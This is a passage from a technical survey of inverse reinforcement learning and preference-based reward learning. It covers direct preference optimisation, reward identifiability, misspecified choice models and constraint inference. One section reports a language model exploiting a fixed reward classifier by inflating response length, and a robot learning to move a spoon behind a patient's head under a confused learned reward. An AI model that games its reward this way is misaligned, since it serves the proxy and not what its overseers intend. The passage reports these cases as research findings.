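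The system trained only on demonstrations often did not try to reach the goal. It had given too much weight to avoiding the block, and in one test the block stood closer than in training, so the penalty for going near it exceeded the reward for reaching the goal. The participants had shown the arm keeping its distance from the block, but not how much closer they would let it get to finish the task. Many participants found the arm hard to steer, and the study doesn't separate the effect of the comparisons from that of using fewer clumsy demonstrations.

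Palan and colleagues also let simulated users rank several trajectories instead of picking a favourite. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of Boltzmann choices, first from all the trajectories, then from those that remain, and so on. The program learned as much from a ranking of three trajectories as from a favourite out of five.

Bıyık and colleagues argue that demonstrations should always come first. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, but a program that already has it can choose better questions. This argument is sound for a single question, but their proof for several questions assumes that picking the best question each time produces a series at least as good as any other method would, which isn't guaranteed. In their simulations, starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better than adding it later. Leaving it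 out did much more harm, especially when there were few comparisons.

### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a popular method for training language models, uses both forms of the choice model. People compare pairs of responses to a prompt, a program fits a reward to their answers with the Bradley–Terry model, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model on that reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward or using reinforcement learning.

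Let x be a prompt, y a response, π(y | x) the probability that the language model gives that response, and π_ref the model before this training. The reinforcement learning stage looks for the π that maximises

The KL-regularized expected reward is Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − α KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

The KL divergence measures how much the new model differs from the old one, and α sets how strongly the objective penalises that difference. (Rafailov and colleagues call this number β, but it acts as a temperature, not an inverse temperature.) If π_ref made all responses equally likely, the KL divergence would be a constant minus the entropy of π, and the objective would be to maximise reward plus α times entropy.

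The solution has the maximum-entropy form, with each response weighted by its original probability:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x).

Substituting it into the objective gives α log Z(x) − α KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best choice is π = π_r.

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible. But the formula can be turned round to express the reward in terms of the policy:

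r(x, y) = α log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + α log Z(x).

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels:

P(y₁ over y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α [log(π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x))])).

Direct preference optimisation adjusts π to make the recorded answers as probable as possible under this formula. The formula determines each response's implicit reward from how much more or less likely the response has become, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. If we treat the robot's routes as responses, with a uniform π_ref and α = 1, a policy of 10% A, 60% B and 30% C again implies that B is preferred to A with probability 6/7.

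Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The size of the step is proportional to the probability, under the implicit reward, that the other response would be preferred, as in ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the language model could degenerate. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, their method did at least as well as standard reinforcement learning from human feedback at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering in dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with making training more stable, while Li and colleagues cite later reports that it can be unstable.

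### Language-model training as inverse reinforcement learning

Text generation suits the maximum-entropy model because it has no random dynamics. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and adding the token leads to exactly one new state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews much of the research on aligning language models from this point of view.

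*LC-ERD* (2026) argues that ordinary language-model training, which maximises the likelihood of the next token, is already maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. A language model gives each possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising. The soft Bellman equations convert Q(s, a) into action probabilities in the same way, so the scores can be read as soft values, and subtracting the discounted value of the next state leaves a reward. But this works for any scores, including those of a badly trained model, so recovering a reward is not evidence that it describes what the writers of the training text wanted. *LC-ERD* calls the recovered reward unique, but only after adding a tie-breaking rule, like the one Ng and Russell used, that selects the smallest reward that fits the data.

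Others infer a reward explicitly. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) treats a language model already trained on human feedback as the expert and tries to reconstruct the reward behind its responses. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares inverse reinforcement learning with next-token training on the quality and diversity of responses. Li and colleagues fit one reward to demonstrations and comparisons by adding the two log-likelihoods, with a weight on the demonstrations. Setting that weight to zero gives standard reinforcement learning from human feedback. They report the largest gains over existing methods when one kind of data is scarce or poor.

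In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) infer a reward from demonstrations using only eight features: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, five measures of topic, and length. They train a simple classifier on these features, their squares and their products to tell the demonstrations from the language model's own responses. The reward of a response is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that it is a demonstration. They keep refitting the classifier as the language model improves.

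They tested the method, called PARED, on a model with 3 billion parameters, using 4,000 demonstrations. They also ran direct preference optimisation on the same demonstrations, treating each one as preferred to a response from the model. Another language model then judged the responses from both methods against those of the original model.

| Training | Share of decided cases won against the original model |
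|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation only | 46.9% |
| PARED only | 72.1% |
| Copying the demonstrations | 79.0% |
| Copying, then direct preference optimisation | 82.0% |
| Copying, then PARED | 85.8% |

Inferring a reward after copying improved on copying alone, although the confidence intervals of the last two rows overlap. The demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, not people, and a single language model judged the results. On a second model, PARED after copying won 61.8% of decided cases, while training on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores won 75.9%.

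Nobody has actually compared the two responses when a demonstration is paired with a sampled response, even though the pair looks like a comparison. Wiliński and colleagues show that the best-fitting score for such pairs ranks responses by the ratio of their probability among the demonstrations to their probability among the samples. The result therefore depends on where the samples come from. If we pair the robot operator's choices with routes drawn uniformly at random, B beats A in 6/7 of the pairs that contain both, which is the correct Bradley–Terry probability. If we instead draw the routes from a model that already matches the operator, B beats A in exactly half of those pairs, and the operator appears indifferent.

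PARED depends on the alternatives in a similar way. When Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier once and left it unchanged, it had learned that longer responses were more likely to be demonstrations. Length distinguished the demonstrations from the language model's early responses, but it was not what made the demonstrations good. The language model exploited this by writing longer responses, which grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, and the classifier ended up rating them above real demonstrations in about 92% of pairs. The share of cases the model won fell to 58.1%, compared with 85.8% when the program kept refitting the classifier.

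## What the data leave undetermined, and what a wrong model of choice adds

Several rewards can fit everything an observer sees, even if the person chooses exactly as the model assumes and the observer has unlimited data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which changes to a reward each kind of data can never reveal. The reward is then identifiable up to those changes. The paper assumes that the observer knows the environment, the discount factor and β. It also lets the reward of a step depend on the state the step leads to, written R(s, a, s′).

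### Changes that demonstrations cannot reveal

Potential shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps. Choose any number Φ(s), called the potential, for each state, with zero for states where the task ends. The shaped reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For example, a robot is either in a corridor or at a charger, and at each step it can stay or move. Its operator values charging, so each step at the charger earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, a potential of 10 at the charger and 0 in the corridor gives the following rewards.

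| Step | True reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor to corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor to charger | 0 | +9 | 9 |
| Charger to charger | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Charger to corridor | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The true reward is positive for each step spent charging. The shaped reward is positive for arriving at the charger, negative for leaving it and zero for staying there. A robot that goes from the corridor to the charger and stays there gets a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 under the true reward, and gets the same 9 on arrival under the shaped reward. Along any trajectory, the shaping terms cancel from one step to the next, leaving only −Φ(starting state). In the soft Bellman equations, shaping lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in state s. The action probabilities depend only on differences between those values, so shaping doesn't change the distribution of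 demonstrations.

The robot with three routes has this problem too if the observer adds a third feature, which is 1 if the robot sets off and 0 if it stays put. The route probabilities determined the weights on progress and hazards when those were the only features, but with the third feature added, each row of this table fits the operator's ten choices perfectly.

| Weight on setting off | Weight on progress | Weight on hazards |
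|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | −2.48 |
| 0.69 | 0 | −1.79 |
| 2.48 | −1.79 | 0 |

The rows differ by potential shaping, with a potential at the edge of the spill. In the last row, the operator likes setting out, dislikes progress and doesn't mind hazards. A short list of features limits the ambiguity only because it rules out such explanations in advance.

Redistribution over successor states is possible only when an action has a random outcome. Suppose a robot that hurries across a damp floor is equally likely to end up dry or wet, and the operator's reward is 2 for dry and −4 for wet, which averages −1. A reward of −10 for dry and 8 for wet has the same average, but it describes an operator who wants the robot wet. Q(s, a) depends on the step's reward only through its average, so a demonstrator would hurry equally often under either reward.

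Skalse and colleagues proved that a maximum causal entropy policy determines the reward exactly up to potential shaping and redistribution. The same holds for the action-based model. Recorded trajectories also leave undetermined the reward of any step that is unreachable from a starting state.

If the reward depends only on the state and action, as θ·φ(s, a) does, hurrying has the same reward whichever outcome follows, so there is no reward to redistribute between outcomes. This assumes that the operator doesn't value the two outcomes differently within the step itself. Any preference for being dry must appear as a reward for later steps in the dry state.

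### What comparisons add

When a person compares whole trajectories, only differences in total reward matter. Shaping lowers each total by the potential of its starting state, so the change cancels if all starting states have the same potential. Comparisons therefore can't distinguish the wage from the prize if every task starts in the corridor, but they can if some tasks start at the charger. Under the wage, a trajectory that starts at the charger and stays there earns 10, and one that reaches it from the corridor earns 9, so with β = 1 the operator prefers the first 73% of the time. Under the prize, they earn 0 and 9, so the operator would almost never prefer the first.

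These comparisons also rule out redistribution, because the operator can compare a recording that ends dry with one that ends wet. The only remaining ambiguities are shaping with equal potential at all starting states and the rewards of unreachable steps. If every task starts in the corridor and the door to the charger is locked, no whole trajectory includes charging, so the reward for charging could be anything.

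Fragments are stretches of a trajectory that can begin anywhere. With noisy comparisons of arbitrary fragments, Skalse and colleagues found that the data determine the reward of every possible step, including a step at the charger behind the locked door. Their proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, which contains no steps and earns nothing. If the person prefers the step with probability p, then

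R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) × log(p / (1 − p)).

If a person prefers one step of charging to no step at all 73% of the time, that step has a reward of 1 when β = 1. This is an odd comparison to ask a person to make, and most studies compare fragments of equal length instead. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step then doesn't change the probability of each answer.

In a fixed environment, unlimited noisy comparisons of whole trajectories determine everything about the reward that unlimited demonstrations do, and more. If the person chooses by the same reward in both cases, combining the two helps only when data are limited.

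### How mistakes reveal the size of a reward

Someone who never makes mistakes always picks the better option, whether it is better by a little or a lot, so their answers reveal only how they rank the options. Under the Boltzmann model, the frequency of mistakes also shows how much better one option is than another.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) shows why knowing the order of outcomes is not enough. A safe option is worth 0, and a gamble has an even chance of a win or a loss worth −10. Gambling is better than the safe option if the win is worth 11 and worse if it is worth 9. In both cases an error-free judge prefers the win to the safe option and the safe option to the loss, so no number of these comparisons shows whether to gamble.

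With noisy answers and β = 1, the person would wrongly prefer the safe option to the win about once in 60,000 answers if the win is worth 11, and once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. In principle, we could use this difference to tell which value is right, but we would need tens of thousands of answers. With β = 0.1, the error rates are 25% and 29%, which a few thousand answers can separate, so a less reliable judge is more informative for this question.

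The calculation depends on mistakes following the Boltzmann formula. If the person instead makes a mistake 1% of the time regardless of the stakes, the observer will infer that the win is worth log 99 ≈ 4.6 and the loss −4.6, and conclude that the gamble is exactly as good as the safe option. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for noisy comparisons rely heavily on the precise form of the noise.

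| Unlimited data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations with maximum causal entropy | Potential shaping, redistribution, unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of arbitrary fragments | Impossible steps only |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the changes for noisy comparisons, and the scale of the reward |
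| Error-free comparisons of arbitrary fragments | Impossible steps and the scale; in some environments, everything but the order and sign of the rewards |
| Error-free comparisons of gambles over whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, unreachable steps, the scale |

The first three rows assume that the observer knows β. As with demonstrations, only the product of β and θ affects the predictions, so a person who picks the better of two options 88% of the time may be a careful judge with a mild preference or a careless one with a strong preference.

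The scale of the reward rarely matters for planning. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an observer who assumes the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly, under both the action-based model and maximum causal entropy. But the scale matters when the reward is weighed against something else. In training language models, for instance, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving α, the penalty for moving away from the original model. The scale also matters when an observer adds up different people's rewards, because people who choose more carefully would seem to care more. And an observer who combines demonstrations with comparisons needs the ratio of their two βs, or one kind of data will get too much weight.

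A negative β would mean the person reliably picks the worse option. If the observer allowed for this, even the signs of the weights would be uncertain, because someone who loves hazards and always chooses badly behaves exactly like someone who avoids them. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that, in general, an observer can't learn both a person's reward and their way of choosing from behaviour alone, even by preferring the simplest joint explanation.

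### Using the reward again

Ambiguity is harmless if every remaining reward leads to the same decision. The wage and the prize both send the robot to the charger, so an observer who only wants it to behave well in that building can use either. Skalse and colleagues show that, in a fixed environment, noisy comparisons and demonstrations under any of the three usual models (optimal, action-based or maximum causal entropy) contain enough information to find an optimal policy. This result is a strong reply to the worry about ambiguity when the aim is to imitate someone, although error-free comparisons sometimes contain too little information, as in the gamble. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that imitation doesn't require the inferred reward to match the person's intentions, but understanding what the person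 wants does.

The reply fails when the environment changes. On the damp floor, the true rewards (2 for dry, −4 for wet) and the alternative rewards (−10 for dry, 8 for wet) both average −1. On a better floor, where the robot gets wet only 40% of the time, the true average rises to −0.4 and the alternative falls to −2.8. Rewards of 29 for dry and −31 for wet also fit the original behaviour, and they would make hurrying worth 5 on the new floor. With other rewards that fit, the observer could arrive at any value for hurrying there. Skalse and colleagues proved this for every state and action whose transition probabilities change, however small the change.

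Their proof requires a reward that depends on the outcome of the step, but potential shaping can cause similar trouble even when the reward does not. Suppose the observer records the prize as a reward of 9 for the action "move to the charger", whatever state follows. If someone locks the door, the robot can earn 9 at every step by pushing against it. If the prize instead depends on arriving, the robot earns nothing at a locked door and the shaped reward remains valid. Shaping preserves optimal behaviour in every environment with the same discount factor, but only if the potential is evaluated at the state the robot actually reaches.

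Observing the same person in several environments can reduce the ambiguity, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed. If an observer watches the operator's robot on both floors and infers averages of −1 and −0.4, the two resulting equations have only one solution, 2 for dry and −4 for wet.

Another is to assume that the reward has a simple structure. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, study tasks of fixed length in which the reward may change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse. They start from a rearrangement of the soft Bellman equations. For any choice of soft values V, the only reward that produces the observed policy with those values is

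rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a | s) + Vₜ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′), summing over next states s′.

Every choice of V gives a different explanation of the same behaviour. Shehab and colleagues look for the explanation in which the reward changes the fewest times. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, extending each interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour in it, then starting a new one. They proved that this finds the minimum number of changes in reasonable computing time.

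Counting equations shows why it helps to assume that the reward is constant over time. With ten states, four actions and five time steps, the policy gives 200 equations. A reward that may change at every step has 200 unknowns, and V adds 50, for a total of 250. A constant reward has 40 unknowns, for a total of 90 with V. There are then more equations than unknowns, so most policies don't fit any constant reward, and the data can refute the assumption.

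They also consider rewards built from as few features as possible, without specifying the features. This requires finding a matrix of minimum rank, which is hard to do exactly, so they use a standard approximation. In several grid worlds, the recovered rewards were easier to interpret and transferred better than those of existing methods. Both assumptions are tie-breakers, like the widest margin that Ng and Russell used, and they help only where people's rewards are that simple.

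### When people do not choose as the model assumes

The results so far assume that the observer has the right model of choice. Skalse and Abate, also assuming unlimited data, asked which errors in that model an observer can tolerate, and found that the answer depends on what the observer needs.

If the observer only needs a reward with the right optimal policies, the action-based model tolerates many errors about how the person chooses. The person need only take every action some of the time and take the best action most often in each state. How often they make each mistake doesn't matter. If the observer needs a reward that ranks all policies correctly, the action-based model and maximum causal entropy both tolerate only a wrong β. A model of perfect optimality tolerates no errors.

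People who follow maximum causal entropy can fail to meet the generous first condition. Suppose route 3 in the earlier example of label bias earns 0.3 more units of reward than either of the other two. Maximum causal entropy still gives the turn shared by routes 1 and 2 a probability of 60%, so an observer who assumed the action-based model would wrongly conclude that the shared turn was better.

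An observer must also assume a discount factor and transition probabilities. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured how far a small error in either can move the inferred reward from the true one. Their distance ignores potential shaping, redistribution and scale. It is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. They proved that no model with the usual invariances can guarantee a distance below 0.5 if either the assumed discount factor or the assumed transition probabilities are even slightly wrong.

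The error comes from the mismatch between discount factors. Suppose the observer assumes γ = 0.90 and the operator's discount factor is 0.89. The observer can add terms based on any potential Φ to the reward without affecting the fit, because the terms cancel at 0.90. At 0.89 they no longer cancel, and each step keeps a surplus of 0.01 × Φ(s′). A potential of 1,000 at the charger therefore adds an unearned bonus of 10 to every step that ends there. Published estimates of how much people discount the future vary by much more than 0.01.

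Few observers would choose a reward with a potential of 1,000 when the true rewards are around 1, and a prior that favours small weights would rule it out. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case and that one contrived pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee. Restricting the possible rewards may help, if the true one is still among them.

They also proved that under any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including both Boltzmann models, two almost identical policies can come from almost opposite rewards. In some cases this does little harm. For example, a person who prefers left to right by 0.01 goes left 50.25% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference goes left 49.75% of the time. Confusing the two gives a distance of 1, but neither person loses much from the mistake.

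The theorems show that a nearly correct model of human choice doesn't guarantee an accurate inferred reward, but they don't establish that typical errors are large. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of human choice caused large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them.

### Judging outcomes or decisions

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people compare trajectories by the reward collected along them. Knox and colleagues argue that this is wrong for short fragments. In their example, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while another avoids a crash with only a scrape. The first has collected more reward so far, but most people would prefer the second.

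They propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far the decisions in a fragment fall short of the best ones:

regret = Σₜ (V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)),

where V*(s) is the reward expected from acting as well as possible from state s. The probability of preferring one fragment is then the logistic function of the other's regret minus its own. Suppose each step towards a goal costs 1. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away both cost 2, so a model based on summed reward predicts a tie. The steps away also put the goal two steps further off than it was at the start, which gives them a regret of 4, and the regret model predicts that people will prefer the steps towards the goal 98% of the time.

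Regret also removes some of the ambiguity. Adding 2 to the reward of every step turns the cost of 1 into a gain of 1, so the best policy becomes avoiding the goal forever. This change doesn't affect people's answers if they judge equal-length fragments by summed reward, but it does if they judge by regret, because different decisions are now best. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited regret-based comparisons always determine the set of optimal policies, even when the answers contain no mistakes.

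To see how people actually judge, researchers taught volunteers a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two depending on the road. After removing volunteers who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

| Model | Average loss on unseen answers | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
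|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model predicted the answers better than the summed-reward model, although neither predicted them well. With about 180 answers or more, both models led to near-optimal driving. With 18 to 91 answers, the regret model did so more often. Knox and colleagues had chosen a second batch of questions specifically to help the summed-reward model, which performed worse than random driving without that batch.

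The regret model requires more computation because regret depends on V*, which the program must estimate for every candidate reward. Avoiding this planning was part of the appeal of learning from comparisons. The model also assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is doubtful in tasks they don't understand.

A wrong model of choice may do only limited damage in a familiar environment. If people judge by regret and the observer fits summed reward, the inferred reward for a step is the negative of its regret. When outcomes are certain and γ = 1, that equals R + V*(s′) − V*(s), which is the true reward after potential shaping with Φ = V*. The best policy stays the same, although a constant added to the reward during fitting could change it. But like the advantage in adversarial training, this reward includes the value of future opportunities, so it may fail in a new environment.

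### Rewards that fit the comparisons and fail in use

A learned reward can be wrong even when every comparison follows from the true reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues trained neural-network rewards on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. A program answered each comparison using the true reward, and the networks received all the information needed to reconstruct it.

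| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth. In front of the face, this works as well as rewarding a shorter distance. But the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot learned to move the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun.

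The learned reward for reaching gave the spinning arm a score of 45.0 and the policy trained on the true reward a score of 3.4. The failure therefore came from the learned reward rather than from poor reinforcement learning.

Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, because the network rewards something that accompanies the cause of the preference rather than the cause itself. Irrelevant inputs make the confusion worse. Performance on the reaching task improved greatly when they removed the joint angles and speeds from the inputs, and fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs they left in. Accuracy on unseen comparisons predicted performance poorly, and some rewards with over 99% accuracy produced bad policies.

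These results are consistent with the identifiability theorems, which assume that people compare every possible trajectory. Here the comparisons hardly covered the space behind the patient's head, so the reward there was practically undetermined. Tien and colleagues recommend collecting more comparisons as the policy develops, so that people can judge the new behaviour the reward encourages.

### Trusting some answers less than others

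More data doesn't help when people make the same mistake repeatedly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A model with a fixed β treats such answers as random slips, so if most people give them, the inferred reward will favour the wrong answer.

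Horter and colleagues therefore give each comparison its own β. A language model estimates the probability D that the person's answer reflects a cognitive bias, and

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(c − D))),

where c is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k determines how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and c = 0.5, an answer with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. The estimate concerns the chosen response, not just the question, so a person who avoids the trap in the Linda problem keeps a high β.

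Changing β for all answers only rescales the reward, but changing it for some of them can change which response has the higher reward. Suppose three quarters of the answers favour a biased response over a sound one. With β = 1 for every answer, the fitted reward of the sound response is 1.1 lower than that of the biased one. If the language model assigns a D of 0.8 to the biased answers and 0.2 to the others, the fitted reward of the sound response is about 2.6 higher.

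They tested the method on two sets of questions, one of 205 and one of 30,000, designed to provoke biases such as anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. In the training data, biased answers outnumbered sound ones by three to one. Language models trained with the varying β were significantly less likely to prefer biased responses than models trained without it, and they did not get worse at unrelated tasks.

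These tests used simulated biased labels, and the right answers were known. When the right answer is unknown, the method lets a language model's assessment override a majority of the people whose preferences the method is supposed to learn. The comparisons alone can't show whether that assessment is correct, because a biased judgement and an unusual but sincere preference can produce the same answers.

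## Why a constraint and a penalty look the same in the data

Under a reward function, a large enough gain can make up for any loss, but people also keep to limits. Scobee and Sastry (2019) argue in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a simple reward with a few hard constraints often describes an expert's behaviour more succinctly than a reward alone. Under the Boltzmann choice model, however, a person who obeys a limit can behave exactly like one who merely dislikes what lies beyond it.

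### Limits on cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs to the usual states, actions, transition probabilities and reward. A cost c(s, a) might be 1 for a step that crosses a hazard and 0 for any other step. Each cost comes with a limit b, and the task is to find the policy that maximises

E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ b.

The limit applies to the average over trajectories, so if b is 0.1 hazards per trip, a robot may cross one hazard every ten trips. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call this a soft constraint, because single trajectories may exceed the limit as long as others stay far enough below it. A constraint is hard when b equals the lowest cost any trajectory can have, usually zero. When b is zero, no trajectory may incur any cost, which amounts to deleting the forbidden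 states and actions from the problem.

### How a limit turns into a penalty

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an expert with a constraint behaves exactly like some expert with a penalty. Their result covers experts who maximise reward plus causal entropy. Write J_R(π) for the expected reward of a policy π, J_c(π) for its expected cost and H(π) for its causal entropy. With one constraint, the Lagrangian is

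L(π, ξ) = J_R(π) + H(π) + ξ(b − J_c(π)),

where the multiplier ξ ≥ 0 acts as a price per unit of cost. Expected totals are linear in the reward, so the terms regroup as

L(π, ξ) = J_{R − ξc}(π) + H(π) + ξb.

The last term does not depend on the policy, so for a fixed ξ, the policy that maximises L is that of an unconstrained expert with reward R − ξc.

We still need to show that the constrained expert's policy maximises L for some penalty weight. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe each policy by the share of discounted time it spends on each state and action. Reward and cost are linear in these shares and the entropy is strictly concave, so the problem is convex. If some policy stays strictly within the limit, a standard theorem gives a weight ξ* at which the constrained optimum maximises L. Strict concavity means that only one policy maximises L at ξ*, so the two experts must share it.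 The weight is zero unless the constraint is active, meaning that the behaviour reaches the limit exactly and would change if the limit were relaxed.

The example of the robot with three routes shows how closely a constraint can resemble a penalty. Suppose the operator values progress at 0.69 per unit and doesn't mind hazards, but follows a rule that the robot may cross at most 0.1 hazards per trip on average. Without the rule, the operator would choose route A (through the hazard) 57% of the time, route B (around it) 29% and route C (staying put) 14%. The rule reduces A to 10%. B and C share the remaining 90% in the same two-to-one ratio as before, so B gets 60% and C gets 30%.

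These are the proportions in the operator's ten demonstrations. The maximum-entropy fit to them gave a hazard weight of −2.48, which is the negative of the rule's multiplier, ξ* = 2.48. No number of demonstrations would let us distinguish an operator who is indifferent to hazards but follows the rule from one who follows no rule but dislikes a hazard as much as losing 3.6 units of progress. This is less surprising given that the maximum-entropy derivation introduced the reward weights as multipliers on constraints.

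The equivalence depends on the entropy term. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example without it, in which two actions have rewards of 0 and 1 and the person may take the second at most three quarters of the time. The best permitted behaviour is to take it exactly that often. The corresponding penalty is 1, which reduces the second action's reward to 0 and makes every policy equally good, including those that break the cap. A perfect planner without constraints never needs to mix actions, so a steady 75–25 split would be a sign of a constraint. It is no longer a sign under the Boltzmann model, which predicts such splits even without constraints.

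The theorem does not quite cover hard constraints. When the limit is zero, no policy can stay strictly below it. An expert with finite rewards also gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty reproduces a ban exactly, although a large one can come very close.

### A cap on one of two actions

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's main example has the same cap of 3/4, rewards of 0 and 2, and an expert who does maximise entropy. This expert would take the second action 88% of the time without the cap, but takes it 75% of the time with it. An observer who doesn't know about the cap infers a reward difference of log(0.75/0.25) = log 3 ≈ 1.10, although the true difference is 2. The remaining 0.90 is the Lagrange multiplier on the cap.

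The inferred reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly until something changes.

| Change | How often the expert takes the second action | Prediction from the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| Nobody enforces the cap any more | 88% | 75% |
| The cap falls to 50% | 50% | 75% |
| The second action's reward rises by 1 | 75% | 89% |

An observer who knows about the cap avoids these mistakes but is less certain about the reward. Anyone whose reward difference is 1.10 or more will take the second action exactly 75% of the time, however strongly they prefer it, so the observer learns only that the difference is at least 1.10.

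A cap of 95% would not show in the data, because the expert would take the second action 88% of the time with or without it. If the reward difference later rose to 4, an uncapped expert would take that action 98% of the time, and the cap would lower this to 95%.

The general result describes every reward that explains a given policy π:

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + potential shaping + Σᵢ ξᵢcᵢ(s, a),

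where ξᵢ can be any non-negative number if constraint i is active and must be zero otherwise. The first two terms are the familiar answer for an expert without constraints. Each active constraint adds a direction in which the reward can grow without limit. The costs enter with a plus sign because the person may want the restricted thing far more than their behaviour suggests. If the observer knows that the robot's operator follows the 0.1 rule, the hazard weight could be −2.48, 0 or +5. With +5 the operator loves hazards and would cross one on nearly every trip if the rule allowed it.

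### What restores identification

An inferred reward is most useful if it still predicts the right behaviour after the limits or the environment change. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that it does so for every choice of limits and all transition probabilities close to the original ones only if the data determine the reward up to a constant added to every state and action. They showed that there are two environments, arbitrarily close to the original, in which only adding such a constant preserves the behaviour in both. With more than one state, potential shaping can change the reward by more than a constant without changing the observed behaviour, so an observer who allows every possible reward can never meet this requirement.

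A shorter list of features can help. Collect the reward features as the columns of a matrix Φ, and collect the possible shaping terms and the constraint costs as the columns of another matrix Ξ. The data determine the reward exactly if

rank [Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ.

The rank of a matrix is its number of independent columns. The condition therefore means that no nonzero reward built from the features is also a combination of shaping terms and costs. An observer who knows the transition probabilities and the costs can check this before collecting any data.

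If we treat the robot's three routes as a single choice, the only shaping term is a constant. When progress is the only reward feature, Φ has rank 1, Ξ has rank 2 and the combined matrix has rank 3, so the condition holds and the ten demonstrations determine the progress weight. If hazards are a reward feature as well as a cost, Φ has rank 2 but the combined matrix still has rank 3, so the condition fails. To satisfy it, the observer must assume that the operator cares about hazards only because of the limit. The observer cannot test this assumption from the demonstrations, because a different hazard weight would have produced the same ones.

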